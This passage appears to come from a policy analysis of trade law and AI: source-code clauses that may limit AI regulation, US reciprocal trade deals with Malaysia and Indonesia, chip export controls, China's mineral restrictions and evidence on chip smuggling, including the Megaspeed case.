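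The US government has put more emphasis on economic security, which was on the agenda of all three negotiating rounds in 2026, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Economic Security*. In July Mexico brought its controls on dual-use goods closer to US controls. The think tank CNAS (2025) has drafted model text for economic security commitments. Depending on the wording of such commitments, a revised USMCA could commit its members both to let information flow and to cooperate on restricting technology.

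### Do the clauses hinder AI oversight?

The case against the clauses is most persuasive for source code. Suppose Canada wanted to inspect the training code of every advanced AI model before its sale. For an American model, this would make access to source code a condition of sale, which Article 19.16 forbids. The article does let a regulator obtain code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A duty that applies to every developer is hard to describe that way, though Canada could argue that each inspection is a specific examination. The exception covers disclosure only to regulators, so Canada could not use it to give independent researchers access.

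The general exceptions might fill the gap, but the government would have to prove that its rule was necessary. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* argues that panels can read the GATS exceptions broadly enough to cover many rules on algorithms. It also argues that panels will probably struggle to decide whether a rule works and whether a less restrictive one would do, because countries regulate so differently. A government with few trade lawyers may drop a rule rather than defend it.

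Governments can also list laws to exempt from some of the clauses. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* points out that the other members must agree to these exemptions. Listing AI laws is difficult because a government negotiating a treaty can't know which ones it will need in ten years.

One counterargument is that AI oversight seldom depends on source code. Reading a model's code reveals little about how it will behave, and regulators usually learn more by testing it. Article 19.16 does not stop governments from requiring tests, incident reports or better security. It also protects only foreign owners, so it does not limit how much code the United States can demand from American developers.

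This reply is convincing for tests of dangerous capabilities. It is weaker when a regulator needs the code itself as evidence, for example to learn how a developer trained a model or whether a chip's software contains a back door. The restriction also affects Canada and Mexico more than the United States, because most of the models they regulate come from abroad and the clause protects the American ones.

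The CPTPP's members may have a chance to settle the point. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council proposed widening the agreement's e-commerce chapter to cover cloud computing and AI governance (PECC, 2025). The members could use the revision to state that a regulator may examine source code before a model goes on sale, provided it keeps the code confidential.

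## What do bilateral trade deals say about chip controls?

Since 2025 the United States has negotiated digital trade and export controls in the same deals. In April 2025 President Trump used an emergency powers law to announce "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from most countries, then offered lower rates to governments that reached a deal. Malaysia and Cambodia signed the first two reciprocal trade agreements on 26 October 2025. Indonesia signed on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

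### Open for data, closed for chips

*Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) closely resembles the Indonesian text in *Indonesia* (World Trade Institute, 2026). In both, Section 3 opens digital trade and Section 5 tightens controls on trade in sensitive technology.

| Subject | Malaysia's promise | Indonesia's promise |
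|---|---|---|
| Digital services taxes | 3.1: none that discriminate against US companies | 3.1: the same |
| Data | 3.2: allow business transfers "across trusted borders" | 3.2: the same |
| New digital trade agreements | 3.3: consult Washington first if essential US interests are at risk | 3.3: communicate with Washington first |
| Source code | 3.4: no forced disclosure as a condition of doing business | 3.4: the same |
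| Duties on electronic transmissions | 3.5: none (the United States promises the same) | 3.5: none |
| Export controls | 5.2.1: align with all unilateral US controls | 5.2.4: align with US controls |
| US blacklists | 5.2.2: cooperate to restrict dealings with listed parties | 5.2.1: the same |
| Trade deals with other countries | 5.3.3: accept that Washington may end the agreement over a deal that jeopardises essential US interests | 5.3.3: the same |

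Suppose an American developer sells a bank in Kuala Lumpur access to an AI model. Under Section 3, Malaysia could not charge customs duty on the model's answers, single out the developer for a digital tax or demand its source code as a condition of entry. It would also have to let the bank send data to the United States, with appropriate protections.

Suppose a cloud company in Johor wants to sell its used H200s to a buyer in Shenzhen. Under Section 5, Malaysia would have to apply controls in line with American ones. It would also have to make sure its companies do not "backfill", meaning supply what American companies may no longer sell.

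The agreement does not help the same cloud company if it wants to buy new chips from Nvidia. Article 1.2 stops Malaysia from restricting imports of American goods except as the GATT allows, but no matching article covers American exports to Malaysia. The closest provision is Article 5.2.4, under which the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls. The only duty that Section 5 places on the United States alone is to work with Malaysia on defence trade.

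The US government's summaries of the deals were milder than the texts. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* mentions "cooperating on export controls" rather than aligning with them. The framework that the United States and Indonesia announced in July 2025, published by The American Presidency Project, also referred to cooperation, but seven months later Indonesia signed an agreement that required it to align.

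Indonesia also gave up a position on digital duties that it had defended at the WTO for years. It agreed in Annex III to delete its tariff headings for "intangible products", which include software sent electronically. The White House's *Trump Administration Finalizes Trade Deal with Indonesia* (2026) adds that Indonesia would support a permanent e-commerce moratorium "immediately and without conditions". The existing moratorium lapsed the following month.

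### How far must a partner follow American rules?

Article 5.2.1 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". This could mean the controls in force when the two governments signed or those in force at any given time. The clause gives no date, which favours the second reading, under which Malaysia promised to follow rules that BIS had not yet written.

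Under the second reading, Malaysia would, oddly, have to help enforce a restriction on its own companies. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or transfer them within the country, and Malaysia would have to align with that rule.

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, insisted in November 2025 that the agreement fully protected the country's sovereignty, according to The Vibes' *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront* (2025). The best support for this view is that Malaysia is to act "through its domestic regulatory process". Under that wording, Malaysia can choose the legal instrument and probably the timetable, but it probably cannot decline to align.

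Malaysia has more discretion under Article 5.1, which covers American import restrictions on third countries. If the United States notifies Malaysia of such a restriction, Malaysia must adopt an equivalent one or agree on a timeline. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, the trade minister who negotiated the deal, told lawmakers that "guardrails" in the text meant the article did not oblige Malaysia to adopt American policies, according to a news report reposted by BRICS Info.

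His strongest argument is that Article 5.1 applies to a "shared" economic or security concern, so Malaysia could say it does not share the concern. Indonesia's version is clearer because it refers to a concern "identified by the Parties". The export control clause has no such condition in either agreement.

Indonesia accepted much more detailed duties on enforcement. Under Article 5.3 of Annex III, published by the World Trade Institute, Indonesia must:

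- block unauthorised exports, reexports and domestic transfers of US-controlled items unless the exporter shows a BIS authorisation or proves that none is needed
- share its export control data to help identify transactions that worry American authorities
- introduce civil and criminal penalties and cooperate on checks of how buyers use the items.

An Indonesian official applying the first of these would be enforcing a decision made in Washington.

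### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia already had its own control on American AI chips when it signed. Since 14 July 2025, exporters have needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to send high-performance US-origin AI chips out of Malaysia, including chips that are only passing through. The act also requires exporters to give 30 days' notice for items not on Malaysia's control list if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the items.

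The Sun connected the stricter measures to the tariff talks with the United States. The measures also came ten days after news broke that the US Commerce Department was drafting chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia therefore had two reasons to act besides any concern about smuggling.

The rule gives Malaysia more control than Indonesia would have under its annex, because a Malaysian authority decides whether to grant the permit. But the rule applies only to chips that leave the country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Johor needs no Malaysian permit, so the rule does not cover the remote access that BIS restricted in November 2026.

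A permit system also depends on exporters applying for permits. In November 2026, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would work with customs and enforcement agencies to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Malaysia also asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's chip buyers, which suggests it lacked a full record of who held the chips.

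### Bargains with larger partners

The European Union's deal with the United States sets out a clearer exchange than Malaysia's does. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. In return, Washington said it would try to make such exports easier once the requirements were in place. The statement also rules out customs duties on electronic transmissions. It is not a binding treaty, but it links the supply of chips to alignment with American security requirements, a link the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements make only with the word "may".

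Taiwan and South Korea bargained mainly over the chips they sell to the United States. Under a January 2026 memorandum, Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States can import a quota of chips without paying Section 232 duties. The United States stated that it intends to give South Korean chips terms no worse than those for a comparable exporter. Japan promised $550 billion of investment in return for lower tariffs.

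These governments had more to offer than Malaysia. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the EU is a large market. They also negotiated over Section 232 tariffs, which rest on a different law from the emergency tariffs and so stayed in force when the Supreme Court struck those down.

### What the Supreme Court ruling changed

On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed its trade deal, the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers law does not let the president impose tariffs. The Trump administration replaced the emergency tariffs with a temporary 10 per cent duty under another law. Malaysia had accepted a 19 per cent tariff, with zero duty on 1,711 product lines that made up about 12 per cent of its exports to the United States, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling*. Most Malaysian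 goods therefore faced a lower rate than Malaysia had negotiated.

In March the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the ruling had made the agreement null and void (Free Malaysia Today, *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified*, 2026). The risk intelligence company RANE (2026) called the agreement's legal status unclear because neither government had given formal notice of termination.

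Malaysia may not have needed to give notice. The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed that they had completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. International law requires a government that has signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose before ratification, but that duty ends once the government makes clear that it will not join, as Johari's statement arguably did.

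Indonesia's agreement takes effect 90 days after a similar exchange of notices, and either side can leave with 30 days' warning. By December 2026 it was unclear whether the two governments had exchanged the notices.

The ruling also weakened the penalty for signing trade deals with rivals of the United States. Under Article 5.3.3, the United States could end the agreement and restore the April 2025 tariff rate, which was 24 per cent for Malaysia. The president can no longer impose that rate under the emergency law.

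Even before the ruling, the clause had gaps. Two days after signing the deal, Malaysia and the other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed an upgrade to their free trade agreement with China. Malaysia could argue that the upgrade was not a "new bilateral" agreement.

The Trump administration then rebuilt its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair trade practices. On 24 July, as the temporary duty ran out, it imposed duties over forced labour, set at 10 per cent for Malaysia and 16 other economies and higher for others (The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026)). Malaysia's lower rate depends on labour reforms it has promised, according to Yusof's *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026). In Article 2.9 of the 2025 agreement, Malaysia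 had already promised to ban imports made with forced labour.

In November, USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce. The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the proposed remedy was duties of 15 to 20 per cent. If these were added to the existing 10 per cent, Malaysian goods could face duties of 25 to 30 per cent.

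Johari had declared the agreement void in March, but he later appealed to it. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports his argument that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having been among the first to sign. His claim is politically reasonable but legally weak, because even if the agreement were in force, Article 7.4 would let the United States impose additional tariffs over unfair trade practices or security. The agreement also has no panel to hear disputes, so each government can only consult the other and act under its own law.

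### What had Washington promised the countries it restricted?

BIS placed Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil under the same licence requirement in November 2026. Of the five, Singapore had the strongest trade commitment from the United States. Their free trade agreement, in force since January 2004, repeats the GATT's ban on restricting exports to the other country. The licence requirement probably breaches that ban unless an exception applies.

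The security exception in the US-Singapore free trade agreement would make it hard for Singapore to win a dispute over chip controls. Like the USMCA's exception, it doesn't list the circumstances in which it applies, so Singapore could challenge little more than whether the United States invoked it in good faith. The WTO's exception is narrower, but the United States could block a ruling there. The free trade agreement also did not protect Singapore from Trump's 10 per cent tariff in April 2025, although it commits both countries to duty-free trade.

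The United States said only that it might take Malaysia's and Indonesia's cooperation into account, so neither country had a promise of chips, whether or not its agreement was in force. BIS exempts shipments to companies with American headquarters, but it offers no similar exemption for governments that agree to align with its controls.

The requirement also covers Singapore, which had already helped with enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is under investigation on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore police and US Commerce Department agents inspected the company together in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). BIS could reply that it needed licences because chips had allegedly reached China despite that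 cooperation. This is a good reason to require licences for Singapore and Malaysia, where Megaspeed operated, but it does not explain why Brazil is included.

### How the five governments reacted

Singapore defended its reputation and avoided criticising the rule. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). The next day, two ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). Singapore minister Josephine Teo said that officials were discussing the licences with the United States and that the Megaspeed investigation was continuing (Stan, *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules*, 2026).

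Malaysia began by seeking clarification of the rule. On 18 November Johari asked about licences and data centres that serve third parties, and said he would tell all 117 approved data centre projects to comply once Washington had explained the requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)). Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data centre boom.

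On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not let them apply to Chinese or other foreign investors. He said the condition required chips American companies make in Malaysia to go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

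That differs from the BIS rule, which restricts advanced chips going into Malaysia. The main text of the 2025 agreement has no such condition either. Anwar may have been describing a demand in talks that were still going on. If so, the United States was asking for control over what Malaysia's factories export as well as what its data centres import.

Five days later Anwar ordered two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects, saying tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He had raised the issue with Singapore, hoped to discuss it with Indonesia and wanted a common ASEAN position, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

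Official reactions from Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are harder to find. Brazil requested a WTO panel against the United States eight days after BIS announced the rule, but its complaint was about import duties. As of early December, none of the five was publicly known to have challenged the chip licences at the WTO.

### Shared security or pressure?

One view is that these governments freely agreed to protect a technology they also benefit from. Malaysia wants American investment, including a $15 billion Google project, and companies are more likely to build there if the US government trusts it to stop chip smuggling. Either side can leave the agreement on 180 days' notice. Malaysia was still investigating chip shipments in November 2026, months after it disowned the agreement, which suggests that its cooperation did not depend on the agreement.

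The other view is that the United States used its market and its chips to make weaker countries accept its policy. Zafrul told lawmakers the deal reflected "the geopolitical reality we face", and before leaving office he acknowledged it was lopsided. His ministry had called the deal a defensive response to American tariffs. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) opens with questions about whether the security articles undermine Malaysia's neutrality and sovereignty.

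The timing supports this second view. Malaysia declared the agreement void within a month of the ruling against the tariffs, so the tariffs were probably its main reason for signing. Its continued action on smuggling is weaker evidence of shared aims than it seems, because Malaysia still depends on the United States for chips. Anwar said of the latest conditions that "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor industry.

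International law voids treaties obtained by the threat or use of force, but not those obtained by threatening tariffs. Malaysia's more serious legal problem is that its agreement with the United States does not reduce its obligations to other WTO members.

The tariff terms already discriminate in favour of American goods, for which Malaysia offered to cut or abolish duties on 98.4 per cent of its tariff lines. The GATT allows two countries to favour each other if they remove duties on substantially all their trade, but the United States kept a 19 per cent tariff on most Malaysian products. Another exporter to Malaysia, such as Japan, could therefore complain that it was entitled to the same duties.

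Aligning with American chip controls would create a similar risk with China. If Malaysia refused permits for China while granting them for Japan, China could challenge the refusal under Articles I and XI of the GATT. Malaysia would have to invoke the security exception and explain which essential interest of its own the restriction protected, because a request from the United States would not be a defense.

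Access to American chips is an economic interest, and Anwar has called both President Trump and President Xi friends of Malaysia, so Malaysia would find it hard to claim an emergency with China. It would do better to argue that the chips would supply the Chinese military. A ruling against Malaysia could be final, because both countries belong to the arrangement that sends appeals to arbitrators.

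## How have China and trade flows responded to the controls?

China has responded to the chip controls mostly outside the WTO, where its complaint (DS615) has not moved past consultations. It has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need. It has also kept out most of the Nvidia chips that Washington now licenses for sale in China.

### Controls on minerals

China responded first by restricting gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared lenses. Since August 2023 Chinese exporters have needed a licence to send either one abroad. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States. In November the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cut American GDP by $3.4 billion.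 That is about 0.01 per cent of GDP, so the ban was mainly a warning.

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of these 17 metals, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles.

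In late September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls so far, which added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods made outside China. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain magnets and other materials if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. China also planned to review exports case by case if they were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses.

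China's rules closely copied the American ones. Like the American foreign direct product rule, they covered foreign goods because of the technology used to make them, and like the American controls, they extended to companies half owned by blacklisted ones. China's content threshold was much stricter than the usual American one, which exempts most foreign products with up to 25 per cent controlled American content, or 10 per cent for some destinations. China had complained at the WTO that the foreign direct product rule forces other countries to follow American policy. China's own rule does not legally defeat that claim, because a complainant's breaches do not excuse the other side's, but it makes the complaint harder to press.

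### The truce and its expiry dates

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China then paused the October rules for a year, and BIS suspended its rule on affiliates for the same period. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

All three suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and both governments extended them only until January 2027. China extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls on 9 November without giving further details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The United States extended its suspension to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Two weeks later, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban, as Open Magazine's *China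 extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reported.

| Measure | Imposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | China | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | China | In force |
| October 2025 rules on five more rare earths and foreign-made goods | China | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | China | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
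| Entity List restrictions on affiliates | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for advanced AI chips | United States | In force, and wider since November 2026 |

The matching January dates suggest that each government is keeping its suspension in place in exchange for the other's. The chip controls are not part of that exchange. BIS tightened them on 19 November with its rule on rented compute, which is aimed at Chinese AI companies, and China still renewed the minerals suspension five days later. The renewal came a week after another meeting between the two presidents, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), so they may already have agreed on it.

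### Why the 2014 ruling may not help

China has lost a WTO case over rare earths before. In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its export quotas and duties on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China defended the quotas under Article XX(g) of the GATT, an exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources that applies only if the government also restricts domestic production or consumption.

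The panel found that the quotas served industrial policy because China's rules together secured the materials for Chinese manufacturers. It also ruled against the duties, because China had promised when it joined the WTO to tax exports of only certain listed products. The Appellate Body upheld the outcome in August 2014. China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015 and the duties that May.

China has replaced quotas with licences, but that alone would not make the controls lawful, because panels have treated licences that officials may refuse as restrictions. More importantly, China now describes the minerals as dual-use goods and controls them for national security, so it would rely on the security exception in Article XXI. The test would be more lenient than under the conservation exception, where a panel examined whether the quotas really conserved anything. A plausible link to security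 might be enough.

The heading on military supply fits some of the Chinese controls. Missiles contain rare earth magnets, so China can easily defend refusing an export licence for a sale to an American weapons manufacturer. Refusing one for a sale to a carmaker is harder to defend, for the same reason that the United States would struggle to justify refusing chips to a Chinese hospital. China's ban on gallium exports to the United States also treats one WTO member worse than the rest, whereas the April 2025 licensing requirements apply to every destination.

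The truce will also make it hard for China to argue that the restrictions it suspended in return for concessions protect an essential security interest. The United States has the same problem with its affiliates rule.

If Washington won a case over the minerals, China could block the ruling by appealing. It could not block a ruling won by the European Union or Japan this way, because all three have agreed to arbitrate appeals. But the case over quotas took 29 months from complaint to final ruling, while Trump and Xi reached their truce three weeks after China announced the October rules.

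### H200s waiting in Hong Kong

China has also limited its companies' purchases of chips that the United States allows them to buy. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to make exported chips report their location. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The H200 followed a similar course. By July 2026 the United States had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

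China was approving imports of H200 chips case by case. Each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). So China's import policy was pushing its companies to use computing power abroad, three months before BIS restricted chips for foreign data centres that serve them.

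In early November about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's licensed sales to China peaked at $2.4 billion in a quarter, which would be only $4,000 for each of those chips. In October a Chinese university's procurement result listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (about $60,000) each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, or the figure of 600,000 is too high.

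The high prices suggest that Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By late October, a dealer's quote in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year. This was only an asking price, and worldwide demand may explain part of the rise, but the increase is evidence against the idea that sales were low because Chinese alternatives had made the H200 unnecessary. More likely, China wanted to reserve much of its market for domestic chipmakers such as Huawei while letting its biggest AI companies have some American chips.

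The United States could challenge China's approval requirement under Article XI of the GATT, citing its 1999 victory over India's import licences. The 1988 ruling on Japanese chips might even cover China's informal advice to avoid Nvidia. But the United States would have to argue that requiring a licence is a restriction if officials may refuse it, and China makes the same argument against BIS's licensing.

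### Did China use export rules to block the Manus deal?

China also controls exports of AI technology. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China put recommendation algorithms on its list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's approval to sell TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer.

In April 2026 China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus, whose AI agent browses the internet and writes reports for its users. The start-up had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta had acquired it that December for about $2 billion, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

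The case began partly as an export matter. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* records that China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on 8 January 2026. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), officials were to check whether the deal complied with the rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data leaving the country. TechNode (2026) reported that the companies had not followed the required procedures for exporting technology.

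When China acted on 27 April, however, it used its power to review foreign investment for security risks, through an office of the National Development and Reform Commission. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that Beijing had never publicly used this mechanism before. The order was a single sentence with no explanation, according to the law firm O’Melveny. Concern about technology leaving China may well have prompted it, but China was not enforcing its export licences.

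O'Melveny also points out that the order prohibited the purchase of the Manus "project" and did not name a legal entity. Legally, an American company was buying a Singaporean one, but China considered where the business had started, much as BIS considers whether a Singapore office has a Chinese parent. BIS publishes its test, whereas Chinese founders who move abroad cannot tell from the Manus order when China will stop treating their company as Chinese.

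Meta gave way even though it had owned the company for months. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that in August Manus told some users it would delete data they had created since the acquisition, and that it returned to operating independently. WTO rules offer little help in such a case because they mainly protect foreign companies' access to the Chinese market, not their freedom to buy technology and take it elsewhere.

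### Trade in AI goods is still growing

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* put trade in the goods that AI depends on, from raw materials to chips and servers, at $2.3 trillion in 2023. It counted nearly 500 quantitative restrictions on such goods in 2024, up from 130 in 2012. Despite these restrictions, the value of trade in AI-related goods was 20 per cent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, and these goods accounted for nearly half of all growth in world goods trade, according to the WTO's October 2025 forecast.

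The number of restrictions is a poor measure of how much they matter, because a licence requirement for one obscure chemical counts as much as a ban on the world's best processors. A count based on what governments notify to the WTO may also miss important measures, since the United States is not known to have notified its chip controls.

American companies alone are buying enough servers to hide a large fall in sales to China, so the growth in total trade does not show that the controls are harmless either. The totals also cannot show how much more trade there would have been without the controls.

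### How many chips do smugglers move?

The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers can't observe the total, so they have to guess what share of the trade is represented by the sellers and shipments that journalists and investigators find.

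A second estimate comes from the Financial Times, which examined sales contracts and company filings and interviewed people in the trade. It found that at least $1 billion of advanced AI processors reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls in 2025, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. At an assumed black-market price of $50,000 per chip, that is 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 a year. This is within the CNAS range, although the two estimates cover different years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to the same letter.

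Criminal cases give firmer evidence about a smaller part of the trade. By November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to the Department of Justice (2026). When it announced the arrests in one case, the department said the alleged exports ran from September 2023 to November 2025. In another case, authorities charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, that case would involve more than 7,300 chips.

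These cases establish a minimum amount of smuggling only if the allegations are true. They are weak evidence of whether smuggling is rising or falling, since more prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. What counts as smuggling also keeps changing as the law changes. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that two businessmen were in custody over an alleged scheme to smuggle H100s and H200s to China, just as Trump said he would allow H200 sales there (Axios' *DOJ*, 2025).

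### How much compute do Chinese companies use abroad?

Renting compute was legal, so prosecutors had no reason to count it, and the public evidence consists mostly of individual deals. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had acquired about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. At about 40,000 TPP each, the chips total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold at which BIS now requires a licence for rented compute.

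The H200 allowances could make the total larger. If ByteDance bought all 100,000 chips it is allowed and kept all but the first 10,000 abroad, it would have 90,000 H200s there, or about 1.4 billion TPP. That is an upper limit for one company's licensed purchases, and the chips may never be installed. It excludes anything the company rents from others.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also bought an unknown number of chips before BIS clarified its rules in May 2026. An unsigned paper that circulated in Washington that month claimed that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The amount of compute abroad could therefore plausibly be anywhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips, and the public evidence does not justify a best estimate.

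### What official records show about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-known suspected route for diverted chips. The US government set out its investigation in a joint statement from the Commerce and Justice Departments on 17 November 2026:

- **2024:** Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation into possible export control violations.
- **May 2025:** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
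- **June 2025:** Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected its site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will presume denial. In its notice, BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the notice does not say any of them has done so. Some news reports went further than the notice. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), for example,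 described Megaspeed as "alleged by US authorities to have diverted" chips to China.

The official documents do not state how many chips are missing, if any, or where they went. No criminal charges against Megaspeed were publicly known in late November. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and says it cooperated with the inspections. Alibaba, which reportedly owns one of the other listed companies, denies that its subsidiary diverted chips.

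Senator Tom Cotton alleged more specifically in October 2025 that Megaspeed was a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, and had received billions of dollars' worth of American chips (Cotton, 2025). The Entity List notice gives "7Road International" as another name for two of the Megaspeed companies. This supports the claim of a connection but does not establish who owns Megaspeed or what happened to its chips.

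If Megaspeed did divert chips, the listing came late. Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, and the listing does not recover anything Megaspeed already had. The listing mainly makes it harder for the company to get spare parts, software and chips from other suppliers.

### What the controls cost American exporters

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, measured the cost of export controls to American companies. It used supply-chain records to find American companies that were selling to Chinese customers when BIS put those customers on its control lists, and compared them with similar American companies that had no such customers.

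The affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would have predicted. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover, and the study found little sign that they found replacements at home or in friendly countries.

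Because the study uses a comparison group, it is better evidence than companies' own complaints about lost sales. It also suggests that suppliers cut back more than the law requires, perhaps because checking each customer is expensive. But the study covers many industries and ends before most of the AI boom. Since then, Nvidia has often had more orders than it could fill, so a blocked sale to China may have meant only a later sale or a slightly lower price. The $130 billion figure is also based on share prices, which reflect what investors feared at the time, and is not an annual loss.

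### What trade data can reveal about rerouting

Customs records are most useful for detecting rerouted trade when a product has its own customs code and few producers. After China banned antimony exports to the United States, Reuters found in 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in five months, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, so Chinese material was very probably being rerouted through them.

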